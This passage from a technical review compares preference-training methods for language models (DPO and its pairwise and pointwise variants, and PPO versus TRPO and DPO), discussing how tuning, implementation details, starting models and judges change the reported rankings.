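Algebra can show how two losses differ, but training runs are needed to tell whether the difference matters, and their results depend on much more than the loss. For example, the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but Lambert recalls that it took people until about the autumn to find the data and settings that made the method work. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular, with the same formula. People also learned that DPO needs a decent starting point. When Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) skipped SFT in *Zephyr*, DPO's scores fell sharply and the model struggled to learn the chat template, the fixed layout that separates the user's turns from the model's.

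A new loss with a good training recipe will therefore beat DPO with a poor one, regardless of which loss is better. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to remove the recipe's effect from the comparison.

### Eight losses in one pipeline

The researchers tested four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) using the same two training stages. SFT on about 208,000 UltraChat dialogues was followed by preference training on the 61,000 pairs of UltraFeedback. The starting models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Separate experiments covered summarisation with the 3B model and mathematics with two Qwen 2.5 models. For each loss, they tried at least six values of beta, in most cases with four learning rates each, and compared the best results. The whole project used about 651 GPU-days.

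Each loss needed its own range of betas because the useful values lie far apart. On the 8B model the best beta was 0.0003 for NCA, 0.003 for DPO and 1 for SimPO.

The tuning was not perfectly equal. Going by the grids in the paper, DPO and IPO each had 18 settings on the 8B model, because the researchers left out the lowest learning rate after scores dropped as the rate fell. SimPO had only seven, all at one learning rate and with its target margin fixed at half of beta, as Meng and colleagues recommend. NCA had 36. Pointwise losses had at least 24 settings each and pairwise losses at most 24, so the pointwise losses had a better chance of a lucky run. The range of learning rates may also have been too narrow. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tried, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO at the lowest, so any of these five might have improved slightly outside that range.

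### What ORPO and ASFT gained from a new recipe

ORPO and ASFT originally trained straight from the pretrained model on a mixed loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested their two-stage version, with SFT first and only the preference term afterwards, on the 8B model with UltraFeedback in both stages, so that the SFT stage brought in no new data. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which correct for the judge's preference for longer answers:

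| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| Original mixed loss, from the pretrained model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT stage, then the mixed loss | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| SFT stage, then the preference term alone | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4% in the same setup. The middle row shows that adding an SFT stage did not help while the SFT term stayed in the loss. ORPO's nine-point gain required both adding the stage and removing the term. This brought ORPO level with DPO, although DPO still led on the raw win rate (20.0% to 17.8%) and on Arena-Hard (17.5% to 15.3%).

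Adding beta to both losses mattered about as much, at least for ASFT. With UltraChat as the SFT data, tuning beta on the 8B model added 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. (The 2025 workshop abstract attributes these gains to the SFT stage and beta together, while the 2026 paper attributes them to beta alone.) ASFT reached 20.8% after tuning, so it had scored about 12.6% with beta left at 1, the value implied by its original formula. That was barely two points above the SFT model it started from.

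On summarisation, tuning beta raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. ASFT trailed DPO by 47 points without a beta and by four with its best beta, 0.001.

### The scores after tuning

In the summarisation task, GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 500 Reddit posts with those in the dataset. The SFT model won 35.6% of the comparisons. After preference training, win rates for the eight losses ranged from 87.2% for ASFT to 92.6% for APO-Zero. Sampling error on 500 posts is about 1.3 points per score, so the 2.4-point spread among the seven losses other than ASFT is too small to rank them reliably. ASFT scored about two standard errors below DPO.

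The chat results have more structure:

| Loss | Type | 3B AlpacaEval 2 | 3B Arena-Hard | 8B AlpacaEval 2 | 8B Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 5.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 6.8 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 6.8 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 6.4 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 6.6 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
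| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 4.8 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 5.1 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, with standard errors of about 0.5 points at 3B and 0.8 at 8B. The Arena-Hard intervals are about one point either way at 3B and two at 8B.

Little remains of the large gains that the original papers reported for pairwise losses. SimPO's reported lead over DPO was up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. After equal tuning, its lead is 0.8 and 2.5 points at 8B, and it trails DPO by 0.9 and 0.4 points at 3B. Some shrinkage was expected because the "up to" figures are the best of several setups, but the remaining lead at 8B is hard to distinguish from noise.

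Gorbatovski and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that after tuning every method does about as well as DPO or worse. On the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate at 8B, ORPO scored 28.6% and DPO 23.7%, a gap of more than two and a half standard errors. Correcting for length cuts the gap to 1.4 points, so longer answers probably account for most of it. On Mistral, SimPO beat IPO on Arena-Hard by 22.3% to 15.9%, which is well outside the error bars, but lost to it on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 by 23.1% to 24.5%. SimPO had a much larger search on Mistral, including seven values of its margin, but the best ratio of margin to beta was the recommended one, so the extra search can't explain much of SimPO's performance. There are real differences between tuned pairwise losses, but which loss does better depends on the benchmark.

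### The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses

The advantage of pairwise losses over pointwise ones did survive equal tuning. On the 8B model, the weakest pairwise loss beat the strongest pointwise one by 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. On average, the pairwise group led by 5.1 and 4.9 points. It also led when each loss was scored by the mean of its three best settings, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the gap. On Mistral, too, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks, though sometimes narrowly. For example, SimPO's length-controlled score was only 0.6 points above Cal-DPO's.

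Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the pattern on the Llama models with a permutation test. Eight losses can form two groups of four in 70 ways, and p is the share of these groupings in which the difference between the two group averages is at least as large as the real one. On the 8B model, the real grouping gave the largest difference on all four measures, so p was 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest value this test can produce.

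The test gives p = 0.014 whenever the four pairwise losses take the first four places, however small their lead. At 3B, the pairwise group led by 1.4 points on Arena-Hard, and p was again 0.014. On AlpacaEval 2, p was 0.014 for the raw win rate and 0.057 for the length-controlled rate. It was 0.443 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers a model grades on a ten-point scale. The 3B results therefore show some sign of the same ordering, but the gaps are small and MT-Bench shows no sign of it.

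The p-value of 0.014 is also weaker evidence than it looks. All four measures were taken on the same eight trained models, so they aren't four independent confirmations. The four pairwise losses aren't independent examples either, since DPO and IPO weight pairs almost identically at the betas that performed best here. And the 2025 abstract had already named the pairwise–pointwise split as the key factor before the test appeared in the 2026 paper. The later runs on Mistral and Qwen are therefore the better check.

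Another advantage of the Qwen experiments is that they used six mathematics benchmarks with answers that a program can check, so no model had to act as judge. On the 7B model, the four pairwise losses averaged 29.7% across the benchmarks and the four pointwise losses averaged 28.8%, though two pointwise losses, Cal-DPO and ASFT, beat the pairwise SimPO. On the 14B model, the averages were 32.3% and 30.8%, and every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. The 14B model had scored 24.0% after SFT, so preference training of either kind raised its score by much more than the difference between the two kinds.

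At both sizes, DPO had the highest average and SimPO had the lowest of the pairwise losses, 1.3 points behind DPO. In Peng and colleagues' mathematics tests, also on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SimPO had led DPO by 2.1 points.

Most pairwise and pointwise losses differ in more than one respect. The cleanest comparison keeps the score for each answer fixed and changes only whether the loss uses the difference between two scores or treats them separately. ORPO and ASFT allow this comparison because both score answers by their log odds. At 8B, ORPO led ASFT by 7.4 points on both chat benchmarks. Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more such pairs for the mathematics tests. One uses the score from AlphaPO, a variant that reshapes the length-normalised probability with an extra parameter. The other uses an f-DPO score derived by reversing the direction of the KL penalty.

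| Score in the loss | 7B pairwise | 7B pointwise | 14B pairwise | 14B pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds (ORPO, ASFT) | 29.66 | 29.03 | 32.77 | 30.78 |
| AlphaPO | 29.45 | 29.22 | 31.58 | 29.23 |
| Reversed KL | 26.73 | 26.43 | 28.39 | 27.50 |

The pairwise version wins all six times, by 0.2 to 0.6 points at 7B and 0.9 to 2.4 at 14B.

The last row fits poorly with the paper's broader claim that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses mainly determines quality and the score is secondary. With the reversed-KL score, the pairwise loss at 14B is 4.4 points below DPO, which is also pairwise, and below all four of the original pointwise losses, so a bad score can lower quality more than a pointwise loss does. Lighter tuning may explain part of the gap, as the reversed-KL losses had a single learning rate at 14B. Still, the claim is safest when limited to the log ratio and the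 log odds, which gave similar results throughout.

### An explanation from prompt bias

Under Gorbatovski and colleagues' capacity hypothesis, a model trained with a pointwise loss must learn both to rank the answers and to remove prompt-specific bias (the differences between prompts in average score), while a model trained with a pairwise loss only has to learn to rank. Pairwise losses should therefore do better only when the task is of middling difficulty for the model. The two kinds of loss should tie on easy tasks, where the model has the capacity to learn both, and on very hard tasks, where it can learn little of either. On this reading, summarisation was easy for the 3B model, chat was too hard for it, and chat was of middling difficulty for the 7B and 8B models.

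To test the mechanism directly, the researchers built a toy problem with 2,000 examples. Each example has a random number as its prompt and two random numbers as the qualities of its answers. In the biased version, both answers get a bonus of 0.9 if the prompt is below one half, which leaves their order unchanged. The researchers trained a small neural network with one hidden layer to score the answers under each loss. They varied the layer from one unit to eight, chose the best learning rate for every configuration and averaged over 1,000 runs.

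Without the bonus, all losses ranked the answers equally well at every network size. With it, the losses were hard to tell apart at one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were clearly better at three, and the results converged above four. The pointwise losses also removed more of the bias, as measured by an intraclass correlation that is near 1 if scores vary mostly between prompts and near −1 if they vary mostly between answers to the same prompt. This correlation fell further under pointwise than pairwise training, and further with three hidden units than with one.

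The toy problem reproduces the whole predicted pattern, but it was designed so that the bias is purely a distraction. The evidence from real language models is weaker. At 8B, the trained pairwise models had higher intraclass correlations than the pointwise ones, as the explanation requires, but the 3B results were mixed on both chat and summarisation. Such a correlation is consistent with the explanation but does not show that removing the bias made the pointwise models worse.

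Another problem is that nobody measured "middling difficulty" independently of the results. A sharper test would take a task where pairwise losses win and check whether the gap closes as the model grows. The paper's only such series is in mathematics, where the gap widened between 7B and 14B. That fits the account if mathematics was still hard for the 7B model, but a narrowing gap would have fit it too. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing the bias is good or bad in general.

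### The starting model and the data

The ranking of losses also depends on how much SFT comes first. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned seven copies of the 8B model on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, then applied every loss to each copy and to the raw pretrained model. After SFT on 10% of the dialogues, about 21,000, every loss reached at least 95% of its score after full SFT. No loss came close to that score when it started from the raw model.

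The ranking changed when models received less than 5% of the full SFT, with DPO and IPO doing best. At 3%, ASFT, the weakest loss in the main comparison, overtook the other pointwise losses as well as ORPO and SimPO. These runs weren't equally tuned, because they reused the settings that had worked best after full SFT, and some of the change in ranking may come from settings that no longer suited the model. Either way, a paper that compared the same losses after a weak SFT stage would have reported a different ranking.

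Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO and several variants on a wider range of abilities, using 13 benchmarks that cover dialogue, reasoning, mathematics, question answering and truthfulness. They applied the methods after SFT, without SFT, and without SFT to a model that was already instruction-tuned. The methods often came close to their best results with a small part of the training data. They improved mathematical problem-solving but did little for complex reasoning. Starting from the instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness.

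According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, that study used one model size and a fixed beta. The same beta regularises each loss to a different degree, so the study's findings about data and starting models, which hold across methods, are more trustworthy than any ranking of the methods.

### Comparisons that still favour a variant

Other papers still report larger gaps between pairwise losses. In *AlphaDPO* (2024), SimPO beats DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 by 3.6 points with an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and by 9.9 with an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), which also tests an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, SimPO leads by 1.8 points with one preference dataset and trails by 0.3 with another, and DPO is ahead on Arena-Hard with both.

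The baselines explain some of this disagreement. DPO scores 20.3% on the Mistral model in *AlphaDPO* and about 36.5% in *Sail into the Headwind*. SimPO scores 30.2% in the first and between 36% and 38% in the second. The training data differ and the exact model version may too, so the gap in DPO's scores doesn't prove that anyone tuned it badly. But that gap is about 16 points, more than any variant gained over DPO in either comparison.

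Some baseline scores come from earlier papers rather than new runs. *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (2024) took its scores for ORPO and KTO, another direct alignment method, from an earlier paper. For DPO and SimPO, it used the published AlpacaEval 2 scores wherever its own runs scored lower. This favors the two baselines, but it also means that the methods in one table did not share a training setup.

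*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the clearest win for a single variant. It compared a range of losses on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and ORPO had the highest average for both base models. No loss won overall on the instruction-tuned versions, where DPO and R-DPO did well on instruction following and general knowledge, and IPO and CPO (contrastive preference optimization) did well on hard mathematics and science questions. ORPO also came first on AlpacaEval 2 with Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B model, but by less than a tenth of a point. At 3B it trailed DPO on both chat benchmarks, so these results only weakly support a general ORPO advantage.

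### Judges, model size and static data

Most of the chat results depend on GPT-4-class judges, and the choice of judge can change scores substantially. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) found that its Arena-Hard results differed considerably from those in the SimPO paper and attributed the difference to the judge models. The pairwise advantage is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem because it also appeared at 8B on MT-Bench with Kimi K2.5, a judge from another developer, and at 14B on mathematics, without a judge.

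The range of model sizes is a more serious limitation. All the models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the gap changed with size within that range, so there is little basis for estimating the gap in models many times larger.

All the methods in the comparison also trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, and Gorbatovski and colleagues say their conclusions may not carry over to training on fresh answers from the current policy. Switching to fresh answers can matter far more than the choice of loss. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) studied Direct Nash Optimization, which trains in rounds on newly generated answers. After three rounds, a Mistral 7B model scored 18.4% against GPT-4o on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Offline DPO scored 7.1%, barely above the 6.8% the model scored before training. These are single runs, and the iterated method also received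 new preference labels along the way, so the 11-point gap reflects both fresh data and extra feedback. The gap is still about eight times the spread between the best and worst tuned pairwise losses on the 8B Llama model.

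## Code details in PPO and the contests with TRPO and DPO

PPO trains on fresh answers by design. It also needs a sampling loop, a reward model and a value network (the second network, which predicts the baseline), so implementing it involves many more choices than implementing DPO. Researchers first measured the effect of such choices by comparing PPO with an older algorithm, TRPO, on simulated robots.

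### Two ways to limit a step

PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization) are both policy-gradient methods. Let u be the importance ratio and A the advantage. Both algorithms try to increase the average of u · A, an estimate that becomes unreliable once the new policy moves far from the old one that collected the samples. TRPO handles this with a constraint:

maximise E[u · A] while the KL divergence between the old and new policies stays at or below δ.

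PPO changes the objective instead:

maximise E[min(u · A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)],

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Both algorithms limit the distance from the policy of one batch earlier. The KL penalty towards the reference model is separate, and PPO for language models normally uses it as well.

TRPO satisfies its constraint by approximating the KL divergence with a quadratic function, finding the best direction under that approximation, and shortening the step until the measured divergence is small enough. Finding the direction takes a lot of computation because it depends on second derivatives. PPO avoids this by taking ordinary gradient steps.

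The minimum in PPO's objective makes clipping one-sided. For example, if ε = 0.2 and a sample has a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of 2, the unclipped and clipped terms are 3 and 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, which doesn't change with the ratio, so the sample contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −2 instead, the terms are −3 and −2.4, the minimum is −3, and the gradient still pushes the ratio down. Clipping therefore doesn't pull back a ratio that has overshot in the direction its advantage favours. Since all samples share the same parameters, updates from other samples can move that ratio even further out.

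### Nine details in the PPO code

Many researchers credited clipping with PPO's better results. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined the standard PPO code in OpenAI's Baselines repository and found nine further changes, which they call code-level optimisations. The PPO paper left out or barely described these changes, and the TRPO baselines lacked them.

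| Optimisation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Applies PPO-style clipping to the value network's loss |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum |
| Orthogonal initialisation | Starts the networks from orthogonal weights, scaled layer by layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training |
| Reward clipping | Cuts rewards to a fixed range, usually ±5 or ±10 |
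| Observation normalisation | Rescales the inputs to mean zero and variance one |
| Observation clipping | Cuts the inputs to a fixed range, usually ±10 |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent between layers |
| Gradient clipping | Caps the overall length of the gradient at 0.5 |

Engstrom and colleagues had enough compute to test the first four code details fully. They trained PPO with all 16 combinations of them on two tasks, using five random seeds and a search over learning rates for each combination. Value clipping did not make a large difference, but reward scaling, annealing and initialisation each did, and PPO reached its highest scores only with those three.

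They then tested PPO and TRPO, each with and without PPO's nine code changes. The table gives the average return, or total reward per episode, for three simulated bodies that learn to move. Each figure comes from at least 80 trained agents.

| Task | TRPO, plain | TRPO with the code | PPO, plain | PPO with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
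| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between plain TRPO and PPO with its code-level optimizations, and PPO scores higher by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When both algorithms run without those optimizations, PPO scores 56 points lower than TRPO on Walker2d, 99 higher on Hopper and 88 higher on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the optimizations account for most of PPO's gain over TRPO.

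The code's share of PPO's lead over TRPO depends on which change comes first. If the switch from TRPO to PPO comes first, the code accounts for more than the whole lead on Walker2d, 79% of it on Hopper and 60% on Humanoid. If the code comes first, it accounts for about half the lead on Walker2d, 90% on Hopper and twice the lead on Humanoid, where TRPO with the code beats PPO. Averaged over both orders, the code's share is above 80% on every task, so it is fair to say that the code accounts for most of the lead.

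The table conflicts with the same paper's stronger claim that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the code is the same. When both algorithms use the code details, PPO leads TRPO by 242 points on Walker2d and trails it by 224 on Humanoid, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. The choice of algorithm matters, but which one is better depends on the task. TRPO also had some advantage, because the researchers searched for its best combination of code options and added a schedule for its KL limit, while PPO ran with the repository's standard options.

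They also trained PPO with the code details but without clipping, again with a search over the options. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. Full PPO was clearly better only on Walker2d. Plain PPO, which has clipping but not the code details, scored lower than the version without clipping on all three tasks.

The code details even changed how far each update moved the policy, which clipping is supposed to control. On Humanoid, PPO's largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit of 1 + ε with or without these details, although the average KL divergence per step stayed within the bound of 0.07 used for TRPO. That divergence kept rising during training in plain PPO, but with the code details it peaked about halfway through and then fell, as one would expect if the learning rate shrinks.

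### A longer contest that TRPO won

Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* and got a different ranking. Their main purpose was to introduce their own algorithm, MDPO, which maximises the average advantage minus a KL penalty towards the previous policy. This is the same objective that alignment methods share, except that the previous policy replaces the frozen reference model, and its exact solution has the same exponential form. The KL term has zero gradient where the two policies coincide, so a single gradient step would be the same as a plain policy gradient step. MDPO therefore takes ten steps per batch.

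MDPO beat PPO on all six tasks they tried, both with and without code-level optimisations. For present purposes the more useful result is how its two rivals compared with each other. These are average returns over five runs of 10 million steps:

| Task | TRPO, plain | PPO, plain | TRPO with the code | PPO with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,382 | 1,281 | 1,979 | 2,051 |
| Walker2d | 2,454 | 424 | 4,473 | 1,490 |
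| HalfCheetah | 1,726 | 617 | 3,751 | 2,041 |
| Ant | 1,716 | −40 | 4,682 | 59 |
| Humanoid | 449 | 448 | 4,414 | 529 |
| HumanoidStandup | 100,408 | 96,068 | 149,847 | 97,223 |

Tomar and colleagues slightly overstate TRPO's advantage over PPO when they write that it wins consistently. The two tie on Humanoid without the code details, and PPO has a small, uncertain lead on Hopper with them. But most of TRPO's leads are far larger than the error bars. On Walker2d, the code details add about 1,070 points to PPO's score, while TRPO with the same details is almost 3,000 points ahead.

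On that task, Tomar and colleagues' PPO with the code details scored less than half of what Engstrom and colleagues had obtained, and their plain PPO scored less than a sixth. Tuning is one likely reason, since Engstrom and colleagues searched for good learning rates, while Tomar and colleagues ran the full version with the settings from the original PPO paper. The two groups also defined plain PPO differently. Tomar and colleagues removed generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which makes advantages less noisy by blending observed returns with the value network's predictions, while Engstrom and colleagues kept it.

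The length of training also mattered. PPO improved for about a million steps and then got worse on some tasks. On Ant, both algorithms scored about 1,000 at that point, so a shorter experiment would have found them about equal. Engstrom and colleagues used 80 agents per figure and tuned carefully, so their evidence about where PPO's usual lead came from is stronger. The later results show that the code details don't make the two algorithms interchangeable, particularly in long runs.

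### Details that matter for language models

Language models take text as input, so observation normalisation and clipping have no direct counterpart in their training. It involves other details instead, many of which concern where an answer ends. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists 25 details from a reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. The reproduction used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

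The first group of details concerns the token that marks the end of a text. Training code fills short texts with padding and ignores the padding when it computes the loss. Many codebases use the end-of-text token as padding, so the loss also ignores the real ending and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues use a separate padding token.

The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end-of-text token, and its outputs elsewhere are nearly always negative. In one example, the valid score is 0.65, while a token in the middle of the summary gets −7.04. A summary that reaches the length limit without ending therefore has no defined reward. The EOS ("end of sequence") trick gives every such summary a fixed reward of −1, which also discourages the policy from writing overly long summaries.

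Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is harmless in many settings but interferes with PPO. With dropout on, the same policy assigns different probabilities to the same token on two passes. The importance ratios then differ from one before any update has taken place, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turn it off. (Limited numerical precision can cause a similar mismatch.)

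Huang and colleagues also initialize the value network as a copy of the reward model, which has already been trained to score summaries, and say that this greatly improves the first gradients the policy receives. Over training, the copy becomes something like a per-token reward model, because it learns to predict the final reward from a partial summary.

Whitening divides a batch of numbers by their standard deviation. PPO code for language models often whitens advantages, after subtracting their mean, and sometimes whitens rewards, without changing the mean. When Huang and colleagues turned reward whitening on, their models won fewer comparisons and wrote shorter summaries. Among summaries of similar length, models with and without it did about equally well. Reward whitening had mainly changed the length of the summaries, and the judge, GPT-3.5, tended to favour longer ones.

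Reward whitening is the only PPO detail in the list that the paper tests by switching it on and off. The others are supported by the reasons given for them and by the success of the complete recipe. That recipe used a single learning rate throughout, and the judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones almost 80% of the time.

The recipe did not always work at the smallest size, 1 billion parameters. Two runs drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They scored higher on the training objective than the other runs, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had learned to write sentences without spaces. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, so someone who reported only one run could have concluded either that the method worked or that it failed.

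Other research groups made different choices. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared their own PPO code with four other open-source implementations:

| Detail | Quark | Rainier and Crystal | FG-RLHF | AlpacaFarm | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value network starts from reward model | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EOS trick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
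| Reward normalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reward whitening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advantage whitening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KL coefficient adapts during training | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| KL clamping | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Several answers per prompt | No | No | Yes | No | No |

No two columns match, and advantage whitening is the only detail all five share. Implementations that share a detail can also use different values for it. For the EOS trick, Ivison and colleagues use a reward of −10, ten times the penalty Huang and colleagues use. "PPO" in a results table can therefore refer to quite different training procedures.

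### Why DPO and PPO changed places

The main comparisons of DPO and PPO date from 2024 and mostly used models of the Llama 2 generation, so their scores are a poor guide to which method suits current models, though their disagreements are still instructive. Shi and colleagues showed that in theory neither method should always win, because the result depends on whether the policy or the reward model is too limited for its task. Xu and colleagues set out to explain why DPO was behind many of the best academic benchmark results while the best-known commercial chatbots relied on PPO.

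Their theoretical argument is that DPO has more ways to go wrong. They proved that any policy PPO can reach by fitting a reward model and optimising it exactly also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies minimise the DPO loss and are out of PPO's reach. The proof uses the three-answer example described earlier, in which the data contain a single comparison. If the policy gives the winning answer with probability a and the losing one with probability b, the DPO loss is

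log(1 + (b/a)^β).

The loss is 0.69 at the reference policy and zero whenever b is zero, no matter how small a is. It therefore doesn't limit how much probability moves to the third answer.

The theorem identifies which policies minimise the loss, but not which of them gradient descent will find. A less-noticed part of it is that if PPO can exploit a flaw in the reward model, the resulting policy also minimises the DPO loss, so doing without a reward model gives no protection against such flaws.

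PPO's own settings had a large effect in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. They began with a basic version that used batches of 64 and added three changes in turn. The first was advantage normalisation, also called advantage whitening. The second raised the batch size, by default to 512. The third made the reference model a moving average of the policy's past parameters, so that it slowly followed the policy. They tested the changes on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for dialogue, scored by a separate reward model, and on a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model for APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The APPS figures are the percentage of problems solved within five attempts.

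| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |

The last row is a form of DPO that trains on answers sampled from the model itself. On programming, it scores well above basic PPO but below the finished version of PPO at every level. If the comparison had included only basic PPO, DPO would have appeared to be the better algorithm on the same models and problems.

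The three changes hardly mattered on dialogue. Together they added 0.012 to the reward, and basic PPO was already well ahead of both iterated DPO and ordinary DPO, which scored 0.611, so the changes don't explain PPO's lead. GPT-4's preferences were less decisive than the reward. On 100 prompts, it preferred PPO's answer 42 times and ordinary DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties, a difference that chance could easily produce.

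The moving reference model changes PPO's objective as well as its code. DPO and PPO share an optimum only if both penalise distance from the same fixed model. When the reference is updated to follow the policy, the policy can gradually drift further than the original objective would allow. Xu and colleagues' best version of PPO therefore optimised a somewhat different objective from DPO, and on APPS the moving reference accounted for the last two to three points.

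Xu and colleagues gave DPO less attention than PPO in these experiments. They fixed DPO's beta at 0.1 and its learning rate at 10⁻⁶, and varied only the batch size in the main runs. In a side experiment, they tried betas from 0.05 to 0.2 and found little difference, but Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that a beta of 0.003 worked best for DPO in their own experiments. For PPO, Xu and colleagues trained for up to 16 passes over the programming data and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score.

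This matters most for the results on CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and ordinary DPO lowered it to zero. The DPO model had begun to write meaningless fragments of code. This collapse is evidence about one configuration and can't establish how a well-tuned DPO run would have done. The two methods also learned from different information, since PPO ran the test cases on every new program its policy wrote, while DPO trained on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs.

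DPO was also sensitive to its starting point. On APPS, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 12.8% of problems on average when training started from an SFT model and 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model. With PPO, the figures were 15.1% and 13.8%.

Safety training produced a similar pattern. A Llama 2 model that had gone through SFT on general instructions gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%. Xu and colleagues then improved DPO's conditions step by step:

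| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| + SFT on safe answers from the same dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| + removing pairs with two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| + removing pairs with two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, second round | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| PPO after the same extra SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The share of safe answers ranges from 55% to almost 100% with the same loss, depending on the data and the starting model. Iterated DPO closed the gap in safety but stayed far behind in helpfulness. PPO also depends on its data. When Xu and colleagues trained on only part of the dialogue dataset, PPO's reward fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544, close to the SFT model's 0.532.

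### The same contest with broader tests

Ivison and colleagues gave DPO and PPO the same data and starting model, Tülu 2 with 13 billion parameters, and scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. They tuned both methods in pilot experiments on two datasets. For DPO they tried three betas and three learning rates, and chose a beta of 0.01 (a tenth of the value Xu and colleagues used) and a learning rate half that of Xu and colleagues. For PPO they tried four KL coefficients and several batch sizes.

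PPO won on all five preference datasets, but by much less than in the programming experiments. The average scores were:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The mean difference is 0.7 points, which Ivison and colleagues report as statistically significant. It combines larger differences that partly cancel. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes from a single dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets together, DPO was very slightly safer. PPO's coding advantage is more dependable because it appeared with every dataset.

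Part of the gain in reasoning may come from the form of the answers. PPO-trained models were far more likely to work through a problem in steps without an example to imitate. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, PPO's lead over DPO was 0.8 points, 64.9 to 64.1. (One sentence in the paper has DPO ahead in this experiment, but the scores contradict it.)

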